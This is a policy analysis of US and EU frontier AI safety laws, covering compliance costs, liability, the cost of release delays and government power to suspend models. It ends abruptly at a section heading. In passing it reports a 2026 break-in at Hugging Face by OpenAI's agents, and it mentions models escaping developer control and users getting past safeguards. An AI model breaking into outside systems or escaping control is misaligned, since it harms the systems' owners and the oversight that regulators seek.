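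The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. They had some reason to, because the figure of 333 hours per company assumes that 15 companies would have to report. If only five did and the total was right, each would need 1,000 hours, which would cost $395,000 at the contract engineer's rate. The highest dollar figure came from Peko Wan, who runs Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. It is unclear how she arrived at that range, but even its upper end is less than 1% of $100 million.

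### Laws that nobody has costed

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost the companies it covered, although it was the most heavily lobbied of these bills. There also seems to be no cost estimate for the final version of the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk, so an estimate would need to cover only a few firms.

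*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two other estimates for the AI Act, that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models and that it could add up to 17% to development costs. Neither is specific to frontier models. For a $100 million training run, €400,000 would be less than half of one percent, while 17% would be $17 million, about eleven times The Future Society's figure. The $17 million would be right only if compliance work grew in proportion to computing, and most of it does not.

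The cost of audits is the biggest unknown. The Illinois audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so no developer has yet paid for an audit under that law, and no public estimate of the price seems to exist. The price will depend heavily on how much auditors get to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that most outside assessments now rely on public information and publicly available products, while a rigorous audit would need deep and secure access to a company's private information. Standards for such audits are still at an early stage. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists extra cost among the drawbacks of outside reviews, along with the risk of leaks and damage to a company's reputation, and suggests versions ranging from minimalist to comprehensive.

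The Future Society's figure for an external evaluation, about $443,000 for the largest models including the likely repeat, is a rough guide. An audit ten times as expensive would cost $4.4 million, or about 4% of a $100 million training run. At that price, the minimum of three reviews a year under the Massachusetts Senate's proposal would cost more than $13 million, a noticeable expense even for a large company. Outside reviews are therefore the part of C most likely to become expensive. Even so, OpenAI supported them when it endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

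The milder laws add much less cost. Under California's SB 53, a developer meets part of the law if it already publishes the required information in a system card or model card, the document released with a model to describe its tests and limits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also describes a new duty to send the state any assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. The firm describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised, although opponents complain about the cost of obeying conflicting state laws.

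### How accurate such forecasts have been

Forecasts of what a regulation will cost are often wrong, and the best-known comparison found that they are more often too high than too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared government agencies' forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of what the rules actually cost. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within its stated margin of error or within 25% of it. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules, accurate for five and too low for two, and they could not decide about the other six. (Their abstract puts the underestimates at six, which matches their count for the cost per unit of pollution removed.)

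New technology accounts for many of the overestimates. Agencies usually have to show that companies can meet a rule with existing methods, so they ignore improvements that nobody has made yet. When Congress decided to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By the time of the study, companies were trading permits to emit a ton for about $150. The equipment that removes the gas from smoke worked better than expected, and power stations found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers.

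Some rules cost less than forecast because companies did not fully comply, and those rules also brought smaller benefits. The same could happen with AI laws if a developer publishes a safety framework and then does little of the testing it describes.

Harrington and colleagues left industry forecasts out of their count because companies may have strategic reasons to exaggerate. They mention a 1980 study that compared forecast spending on pollution equipment with the spending companies later reported. The Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

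Their findings are weak evidence about AI. They studied agencies with long experience of estimating what rules would cost, whereas The Future Society had an interest in a low number and Rinehart in a high one. Engineers also knew roughly what pollution equipment could do, while methods for testing a model for dangerous capabilities are still changing. It is therefore safest to check how large an error would matter. If The Future Society's estimate were ten times too low, compliance would cost about $15 million per model. That would be a serious expense for a $100 million training run, about 15% of its budget, but only 1.5% of a $1 billion budget.

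### Costs that both estimates leave out

Harrington and colleagues list several costs that agencies' forecasts usually omit, including managers' attention, disrupted production and discouraged investment. They cite economic models in which the long-run cost of American environmental regulation to society is 30% to 50% higher than what companies spend on compliance. An extra 50% would add less than $1 million to The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs. In AI, though, some of the omitted costs could be much larger than the cost of the paperwork.

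The Future Society's estimate for Article 28b covered only the tests and the documents, not the cost of making a model safer if a test found a problem, even though the article demanded "appropriate levels" of safety and cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses reports in which a developer argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough to release. It separates the cost of writing such a report from the cost of managing the risks well enough to support that argument. A company that already manages risks to a high standard would pay little beyond the writing, but other companies would pay for both. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the cost of SB 1047's shutdown capability.

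The other large omission is the cost of delay. Article 28b would have applied before release, and The Future Society assumed that a model trained with 10^26 operations would need more than five months of internal testing and, with the likely repeat, nearly six months of external evaluation. It counted the salaries for those months but not the cost of waiting. A developer could do much of the testing during training and might lose no time. But if its cost of capital is 10% a year, each month that a €1.99 billion investment sits idle costs about €17 million, nearly twelve times the total estimated compliance cost. Rinehart's estimate of hours also omits delay, and neither estimate includes the cost of being sued.

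In a letter to Newsom of August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended SB 1047 "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". No other developer is known to have told him in writing that it could afford the bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks similar to the one the bill required, so compliance would have cost them less than it would have cost competitors that had none. Google and OpenAI still opposed the bill.

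Anthropic still thought the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and objected to the identity checks on cloud customers, though it expected these burdens to be manageable if the state was sensible about them. It gave more space to the audits, worrying that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would then judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". It also worried that the attorney general could seek a court order against a developer before any harm had occurred.

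## Legal liability for harm done with a model

Victims can already sue an AI company over harm someone did with its model. In May 2026, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to use firearms and when to attack to cause the most casualties. The allegations may prove false, but the family did not need a frontier AI law to sue. The strength of the liability objection to SB 1047 therefore depends on how much the bill would have added to what courts could already do.

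### What negligence law already allows

California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited this rule, from section 1714 of the Civil Code, in its analysis of SB 1047. Suppose an attacker uses a model to plan the release of a pathogen, and the families of the dead sue the developer. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach helped cause the deaths, and that they suffered a loss. They might prove the breach with evidence that the developer saw a worrying test result and released the model anyway. Causation would be harder to prove if the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library.

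Courts can hold a business partly responsible for a stranger's crime if the business could have foreseen it and failed to take sensible precautions, so an attacker's crime would not automatically excuse the developer. Few attackers could pay for a catastrophe, so the developer might have to pay most of the damages. In California, a defendant that was only partly at fault may have to pay all of the victims' economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

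In an August 2, 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that existing law exposes developers much less than this. Most software comes with a contract between developer and user, and California courts often refuse to let one party to a contract sue the other for negligence over purely financial losses. That helps a developer whose customer loses money when the software fails, but it helps much less against people injured in an attack, who signed no contract and whose injuries are physical.

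### What SB 1047 would have added

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes a model committed with little human oversight, if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, such as in a library book.

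Families suing under ordinary negligence law might first have to persuade a court that an AI developer owes a duty of care to strangers. SB 1047 would have settled that question for lawsuits by the attorney general. It would not have given victims a new right to sue, although they could probably have cited a violation as evidence in their own negligence cases.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would also have considered how good its safety framework was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. None of these would have been decisive. A careful developer could have cited its framework in its defence, while one that had ignored its own framework would have made the state's case much easier.

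For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later one, according to the law firm Pillsbury. After the August amendments, these penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that spent $100 million on computing would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one.

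The table compares these penalties and two possible damages awards with the compliance cost of about $1.5 million per model implied by The Future Society's European estimate. The last column gives the chance of having to pay at which the expected payment would equal that cost.

| Payment | Amount | Chance at which it equals compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| First violation, $100 million run | $10 million | 15% |
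| Later violation, $100 million run | $30 million | 5% |
| First violation, $1 billion run | $100 million | 1.5% |
| Later violation, $1 billion run | $300 million | 0.5% |
| Damages at the bill's $500 million floor | $500 million | 0.3% |
| Damages of $10 billion | $10 billion | 0.015% |

For a company that trained a $1 billion model, a 2% chance of a first penalty would have had a higher expected cost than compliance. After a catastrophe, damages would matter more than penalties because they depend on the harm done rather than on the model's training cost.

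### Whether developers can foresee and prevent misuse

Opponents argued that developers cannot foresee or control what other people do with their models. Meta and both trade coalitions made versions of this claim. If developers are liable anyway, opponents argued, their exposure has no limit, and one lawsuit could cost more than any compliance budget.

The claim that developers cannot foresee what their models will do is weak for the harms SB 1047 covered. The leading developers already had safety frameworks, and as Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter of July 23, 2024, sixteen companies had each promised in Seoul that May to publish one. A developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons can hardly argue that it never imagined the danger. It could not predict who would attack or when, but under negligence law usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

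Developers argue more convincingly that they can't fully control how their models are used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but some users will get past its safeguards. It has much less control over a model that others have downloaded and altered. This was worrying because an early version of the bill, the California Legislature's July 3 text, required a safety framework that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the only guidance on this phrase was that it did not mean certainty.

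In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, a standard courts have applied for generations. They also changed "enabling" to "materially enabling" throughout the definition of critical harm. A developer whose safeguards failed despite sensible precautions would then have had a good defence. The September coalition still doubted that anyone could meet the standard. That doubt had some basis, because no court had yet decided what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, but developers face the same uncertainty under negligence law without SB 1047.

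Anthropic had already addressed the comparison with engine makers before the September coalition made it. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. But it argued that AI models are different because developers can in principle train them to refuse to help with destructive acts, and that developers therefore have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Anthropic saw the bill as mostly strengthening and clarifying existing tort law.

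### How much the exposure would have grown

According to Andreessen Horowitz's summary of his July 1 letter, Wiener also argued that the bill created no new liability for startups, because developers were already liable under existing law and the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. The firm replied that penalties of 10% and 30%, along with orders to shut down or delete a model, went well beyond what tort law allows.

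Both had a point, because the bill's state penalties were new but developers could already face damages with no fixed ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe costing $10 billion, and a 30% chance that a court would then hold the developer responsible for all of it. Without SB 1047, expected liability would be $3 million. If the bill raised the second chance to 50%, expected liability would rise by $2 million to $5 million. A penalty of 10% of the cost of a $1 billion training run would add another $50,000 to expected liability.

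By these estimates, the bill's extra liability would have cost slightly more than compliance. If SB 1047 had raised the chance of a developer being held responsible only from 30% to 31%, the extra damages would have been $100,000. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, because no court has ruled on such a catastrophe. One lawsuit could outweigh any compliance budget, but that was already so before Wiener introduced the bill.

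Andreessen Horowitz also exaggerated how many companies would face this liability. It wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but a startup making small changes would have stayed below the bill's fine-tuning threshold and so had none of a developer's duties. The firm also said at least three existing models exceeded that threshold, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, but the threshold did not apply to models trained from scratch.

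The firm was right that the bill might eventually cover some startups. It said several of its own startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill's threshold was that much in computing costs for a single model, and a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model.

Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about criminal liability had a firmer basis in the bill's text. The July version still required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The firm accepted that perjury requires a deliberate act, but worried that officers would have to judge how large the risks were and might be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely disaster. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to the state. Anthropic also wanted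 the references to perjury removed. Legislators removed them in August, leaving an ordinary statement of compliance.

### Anthropic's case for liability after harm

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it to rely on liability after a catastrophe. The company objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, under which the state could sue over an inadequate safety framework before anyone had been hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own framework, with its chief executive involved, but still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product.

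Under its proposal, developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety framework, but the state would not decide what went into it. The state could still act if a developer published nothing, failed to implement its framework, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weakness in the framework materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else carried out the attack.

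The trade coalitions treated responsibility for other people's misuse as a fundamental flaw, while Anthropic called its version of that responsibility "the core of the proposal". Anthropic thought its approach would appeal to companies that doubted catastrophic risk, since they could skip precautions they considered pointless and accept the consequences if they were wrong.

Anthropic had an interest in this arrangement. It described its own framework as the first in the industry, and a company has less to fear from a rule that compares developers' precautions if it expects a court to find its own better. The proposal is also a weak way to prevent catastrophes, because a developer worth $5 billion that does $50 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives such a developer too little reason to be careful. Anthropic wrote that private companies lack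 adequate incentives to manage these risks.

### The proposed liability shield in Illinois

On February 4, 2026, Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would protect developers from liability for a critical harm unless they had caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. A developer with a similar framework could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

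Negligence would therefore no longer have been enough to make a developer liable when at least 100 people died or were seriously injured, or when property damage reached $1 billion. If terrorists had used a model to build a chemical weapon that seriously injured 99 people, the victims could have sued the developer for negligence, but with 100 injured they would have had to prove recklessness or intent. The protection would have covered harm from weapons of mass destruction and from crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention, but not from a cyberattack that a human hacker directed with a model's help.

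OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness to hold companies liable for harm from highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible".

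In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield. She said that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that it had not addressed the shield. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made the safety framework and the report conditions for receiving the shield, so without the shield a developer had no duty to publish either. According to Transformer, the sponsor had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

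The bill never reached a vote. The Senate set a committee deadline of March 27, extended it three times, and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. As of mid-June, that was the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. Unlike SB 3444, it included third-party audits and did not shield companies from liability. Legal Examiner notes that SB 315 gives people hurt by AI no legal claim of their own but leaves them free to sue under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI's support for both bills shows that it was willing to accept protection from liability but did not need it to back a safety law, at least one that added no new liability to victims. Transformer mentions that the company may have changed its mind about the risks or noticed how unpopular the shield was.

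Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower safe harbour in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors their AI products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. Developers would have to publish a model card and the specification for how the model should behave, and explain its known limits to those professionals. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. Because it covers only professional use, the Act would not protect developers from being sued over a terrorist's use of their model, the liability that opponents of SB 1047 feared most.

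### Which opponents had reason to fear liability

Meta had the clearest reason to fear liability, because SB 1047 covered large models and Meta releases its models for others to modify. Its public objections also focused on responsibility for other people's conduct. Liability was probably one reason Meta opposed the bill, though its letter does not show whether Meta would have dropped its opposition if the liability had been removed.

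Liability is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's and Google's opposition, since their public objections to SB 1047 were mainly about other issues. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it cared about liability, but that support came two years later, when the company had many more users and faced more lawsuits. Google's position on liability is less clear.

Anthropic accepted liability after harm occurred but wanted less enforcement beforehand, so liability itself did not drive its objections. It also opposed SB 3444, which would have protected Anthropic from liability as much as it protected OpenAI.

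Liability could affect Andreessen Horowitz only through its investments, and most of its portfolio companies were too small for the bill to cover. The trade coalitions' letters do not show which of their members cared about liability.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide a rough check on whether liability drove the opposition, because both contain far less of it than SB 1047. Neither gives victims a new right to sue. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, while SB 1047 would have allowed $100 million for a first violation on a $1 billion training run. Trade associations still opposed both bills. In New York, part of the dispute was over third-party audits.

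Disclosure laws can still increase liability indirectly, since a victim's lawyer can use a published framework to show that a company broke its own promises. This probably adds much less liability than SB 1047's penalties and statutory duty would have. Both newer bills became law, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so opposition did weaken when the liability shrank. But SB 53 also omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models, and any of these changes could have reduced the opposition.

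## Government power to delay or block a release

In 2024 Anthropic was willing to share liability if a flaw in its safety framework helped cause a catastrophe, but it did not want California to act against a developer before any harm had happened. Early state action can delay a release, which costs the company money from the first week, whereas damages may come years later or never.

### Pre-harm enforcement in the first SB 1047

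Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in state government. According to a California Assembly analysis, committee amendments would have put the division under a new Board of Frontier Models and let it change the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. Developers would have had to consider state guidance when writing their safety frameworks, although the agencies had not yet written any. If the state thought a framework was inadequate, it could have sued for large penalties even if the model had harmed nobody.

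The bill did not make developers apply for a permit before release, so any delay would have come from a court order or from a developer's own caution. A court could have ordered a company to delete its model. In its July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) called deletion an extreme remedy for an asset that takes so much time and money to create. It proposed that the developer keep a few copies under tight security instead.

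Anthropic mainly argued that the state might enforce the wrong precautions, because the division's staff would have had a broad, vague mandate and no experience building frontier models. It thought others could reasonably worry that the division would follow a political agenda and harm startups as well as large developers. It also pointed out that a training run can last several months, so a developer could not describe every later test in full before training began. It added that another clause might have barred outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

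In August, legislators removed the division and cut back most of the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders, called injunctions, under any part of the bill. It was also concerned about the Government Operations Agency, which took over some of the division's powers and would write binding rules for auditors.

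The second worry was that the agency's guidance on safety frameworks, though not binding, could still be used against developers. Auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. If the agency's rules for auditors treated its guidance as the standard for reasonable care, a developer that departed from the guidance could fail its audit, and the attorney general could cite the failure when asking for an injunction. Anthropic did not expect this to happen, but it found the wording ambiguous enough to mention.

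States can also seek such orders without a frontier AI law. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, the states want the court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. It is unclear whether a court would grant that.

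### What a week's delay costs

A company's revenue gives a rough idea of the cost of delay. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026), citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $1.25 billion a week. A delayed release would cost Anthropic only the extra revenue from the new model, because customers would keep paying for its older ones. No developer publishes that figure.

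The table therefore uses three assumptions about the extra revenue, each a share of the $65 billion. The last column shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as compliance, which The Future Society estimates at about $1.5 million per model.

| Extra revenue from the new model | One week's delay | Three weeks' delay | Delay that costs as much as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | 20 hours |
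| 10% | $125 million | $375 million | 2 hours |
| 30% | $375 million | $1.1 billion | 40 minutes |

On the middle assumption, a law that created a 1.2% chance of a one-week delay would cost the company as much in expected lost revenue as in compliance work. The loss of profit would be smaller than the loss of revenue. If serving customers takes half of each dollar, it would be half as large. Some customers would buy a week later, which lowers the cost, while others might move to a competitor and stay there, which raises it. Even with these adjustments, a week's delay would probably cost more than compliance.

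The federal government has already imposed an interruption of this length: in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If those models brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the suspension would have cost it up to $375 million at July's revenue rate.

### The dispute in Massachusetts

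The original draft of the Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill required large developers to set safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue those that broke the rules. It did not require outside reviews. It only created a commission to consider third-party auditors, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. An amendment from Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the review requirement.

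Under the amendment, a large developer would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models at least every 180 days. The report would also cover models used only internally that are materially more capable than anything the developer has released. The developer would have to hire an outside evaluator within 30 days of each report, and at least once every 120 days.

The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would also say whether the developer had blacked out too much of its public report and whether they disagreed with its conclusions. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and would publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them. The developer could pay them at market rates but could not tie payment to the result. A separate yearly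 audit would check whether the developer had followed the law.

Ryan reports that Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company has argued that states should adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. OpenAI replied that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people against the dangers the senators fear. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the yearly Illinois audit to a car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

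On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold, asking them to copy Illinois (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, a short summary of reporting by The Information). OpenAI later added that it wanted independent assessments handled federally. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and a company's compliance would be uncertain.

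The amendment's text only partly supports OpenAI's warning about delay. It does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. A developer could release a model the day after one review ended and have up to four months before the next was due.

Evaluations could still delay a release indirectly. If each one took three months, as The Future Society assumed for the largest models, evaluators would be at work for nine months of the year, and the developer's researchers would have to answer their questions while preparing the next model. A company might also hold back a release if it expected an evaluator to declare publicly that the model was too dangerous. Fowler's comparison is fair about how much deeper the evaluations would go, but it does not show that they would stop a release.

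The amendment's text gives some support to Google's complaint. The attorney general would have a year to produce a plan that includes standards for evaluators, but the evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027.

On November 17, 2026, Massachusetts House majority leader Michael Moran said he did not believe the legislature would finish all 13 bills then in negotiation (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026). All 13 were still in negotiation on November 30 (Boston 25 News, *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill 'paralysis' is delaying energy affordability bill*, 2026). If the economic development bill does not reach the governor by January 5, it expires and senators would have to start again.

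### Federal powers to block a model

Two federal proposals would go further than Massachusetts by letting the government stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations that assess developers.

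Anthropic drafted the other proposal itself. Politico revealed in October 2026 that the company had shared the bill with a few congressional offices. According to CNA, independent evaluators would periodically examine AI developers and their models. The evaluators would be registered with the Commerce Department and might be paid by the developers they examine. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

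The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger, with either over 50 people likely to be killed or badly hurt or losses likely to exceed $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz also thinks it is weaker on balance. He objects most to the sequence of events, arguing that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and let the company challenge the order afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. He adds that the evaluator, whom the developer would probably choose, might be the government's only source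 of information from inside the company.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the need for a judge. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but without setting the bar so high that the power was never used. He likened the procedure to urgent orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, and that even for those the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

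The blocking threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties also drew criticism. Mowshowitz notes that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have come near it. He thinks any sensible law should at least have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Cimino had an answer to that, since the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The threshold is harder to defend on this evidence, because such an incident might be the best warning anyone gets. Cimino said Anthropic had copied the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz did welcome the court's power to halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release.

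### How well control over release explains the opposition

Fear of early enforcement explains Anthropic's position on SB 1047 fairly well. The company named it as a central concern in July 2024 and became more favorable to the bill in August, when legislators removed most of the early enforcement provisions. Anthropic also believed that provisions outside the bill's core had caused much of the wider opposition. But Google and OpenAI still opposed the amended bill, which suggests that early enforcement was not every company's main reason. Neither made it the main complaint in the parts of their letters that became public.

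OpenAI and Google oppose a Massachusetts proposal that gives the state no power to block anything, so fear of blocking cannot be their reason. OpenAI may oppose it because it fears delay. But Anthropic supports the proposal, even though it would face the same reviews and the losses in the table are based on its revenue. Its costs may be somewhat lower because, as Cimino mentioned, it already has experience with outside evaluators. Anthropic may also gain a reputation for caution, or think the reviews are worth a delay.

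It is harder to explain why a developer would want the government to have the power to block its models. President Trump asked a version of this question on September 14: when had an industry's leaders ever called for rules that would bankrupt them? Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had urged the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN. Agreeing that the industry should slow down commits a developer to less than backing a law that lets the government stop a particular model. Anthropic went further and put such a power into a draft bill.

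One possible reason is that the government had already shown it could stop Anthropic's models without such a law. A statute that set a high threshold and involved a judge could make another suspension less likely. If, for illustration, it cut the yearly chance of a three-week suspension from 10% to 5%, and each suspension cost $375 million, the law would save the company an average of almost $19 million a year. Politico reported that the draft would bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, which fits this explanation. However, Cimino said the new power would not replace the government's existing national security authorities, which could still be used to interrupt a release.

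Anthropic may also have changed its mind about what regulators could sensibly require. In August 2024 it told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once developers had learned which precautions worked. Two years later it supported the Massachusetts reviews. Google cannot have shared this view, since it objected in Massachusetts that nobody had yet settled how to test a model. NetChoice made a similar complaint about Illinois's much lighter yearly audits when it asked the governor to veto the bill.

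## Duties without settled standards

Opponents of SB 1047 complained about missing testing standards in 2024, before Google raised the same objection to the Massachusetts reviews, but they usually treated this as part of a broader criticism that the bill was vague. That criticism covered three different problems. A developer might not know which models and harms the law covered, or it might know the scope but not how much risk the legal standard allowed. It might also understand both and still have no accepted test for whether its model was safe enough. Legislators can fix the scope by redrafting, and courts can clarify the standard case by case, but only researchers can produce a test that works.

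### What the bill's wording left open

The complaint about scope was strongest in the spring of 2024, when the trade coalition's letter, SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), fairly objected to a clause on models that "could be reasonably expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with one above the compute threshold. By mid-June legislators had replaced the clause with the $100 million cost threshold. The complaint about cloud prices in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) was weaker, because the bill used the price "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which required only a sensible estimate.

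The list of harms was also open-ended. After weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks costing $500 million, it added other grave harms "of comparable severity". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote against the amended bill, claimed that the definition covered automated phishing campaigns. Such a campaign would have counted only if it did damage on the scale of the other harms listed.

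The final text of SB 1047 had one gap. Developers had to manage the risks of altered copies of their models, but the California Legislature defined a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy that someone had altered for $50,000. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document favourable to the bill, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, so the drafters may not have intended the gap.

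The legal standard in the spring version of the bill was a "reasonable margin for safety", which the June version changed to "reasonable assurance". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face shared Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the second phrase. The three organizations called its definition ("does not mean full certainty or practical certainty") open-ended and asked legislators to work out a fuller one with open-source developers, academics and businesses. The August version switched to reasonable care but still banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without specifying the probability at which a risk became unreasonable.

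The lack of settled tests mattered most in the early versions. The spring version required a developer to "incorporate all applicable covered guidance", which included industry best practices, before it could claim an exemption from the bill's main duties. The coalition objected that the industry was still arguing over what those practices were. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June version required a safety framework to identify "specific tests that would be sufficient" to give reasonable assurance. This would have been hard to do when nobody knew which tests were sufficient. The final text required only a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk.

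### One developer's tests

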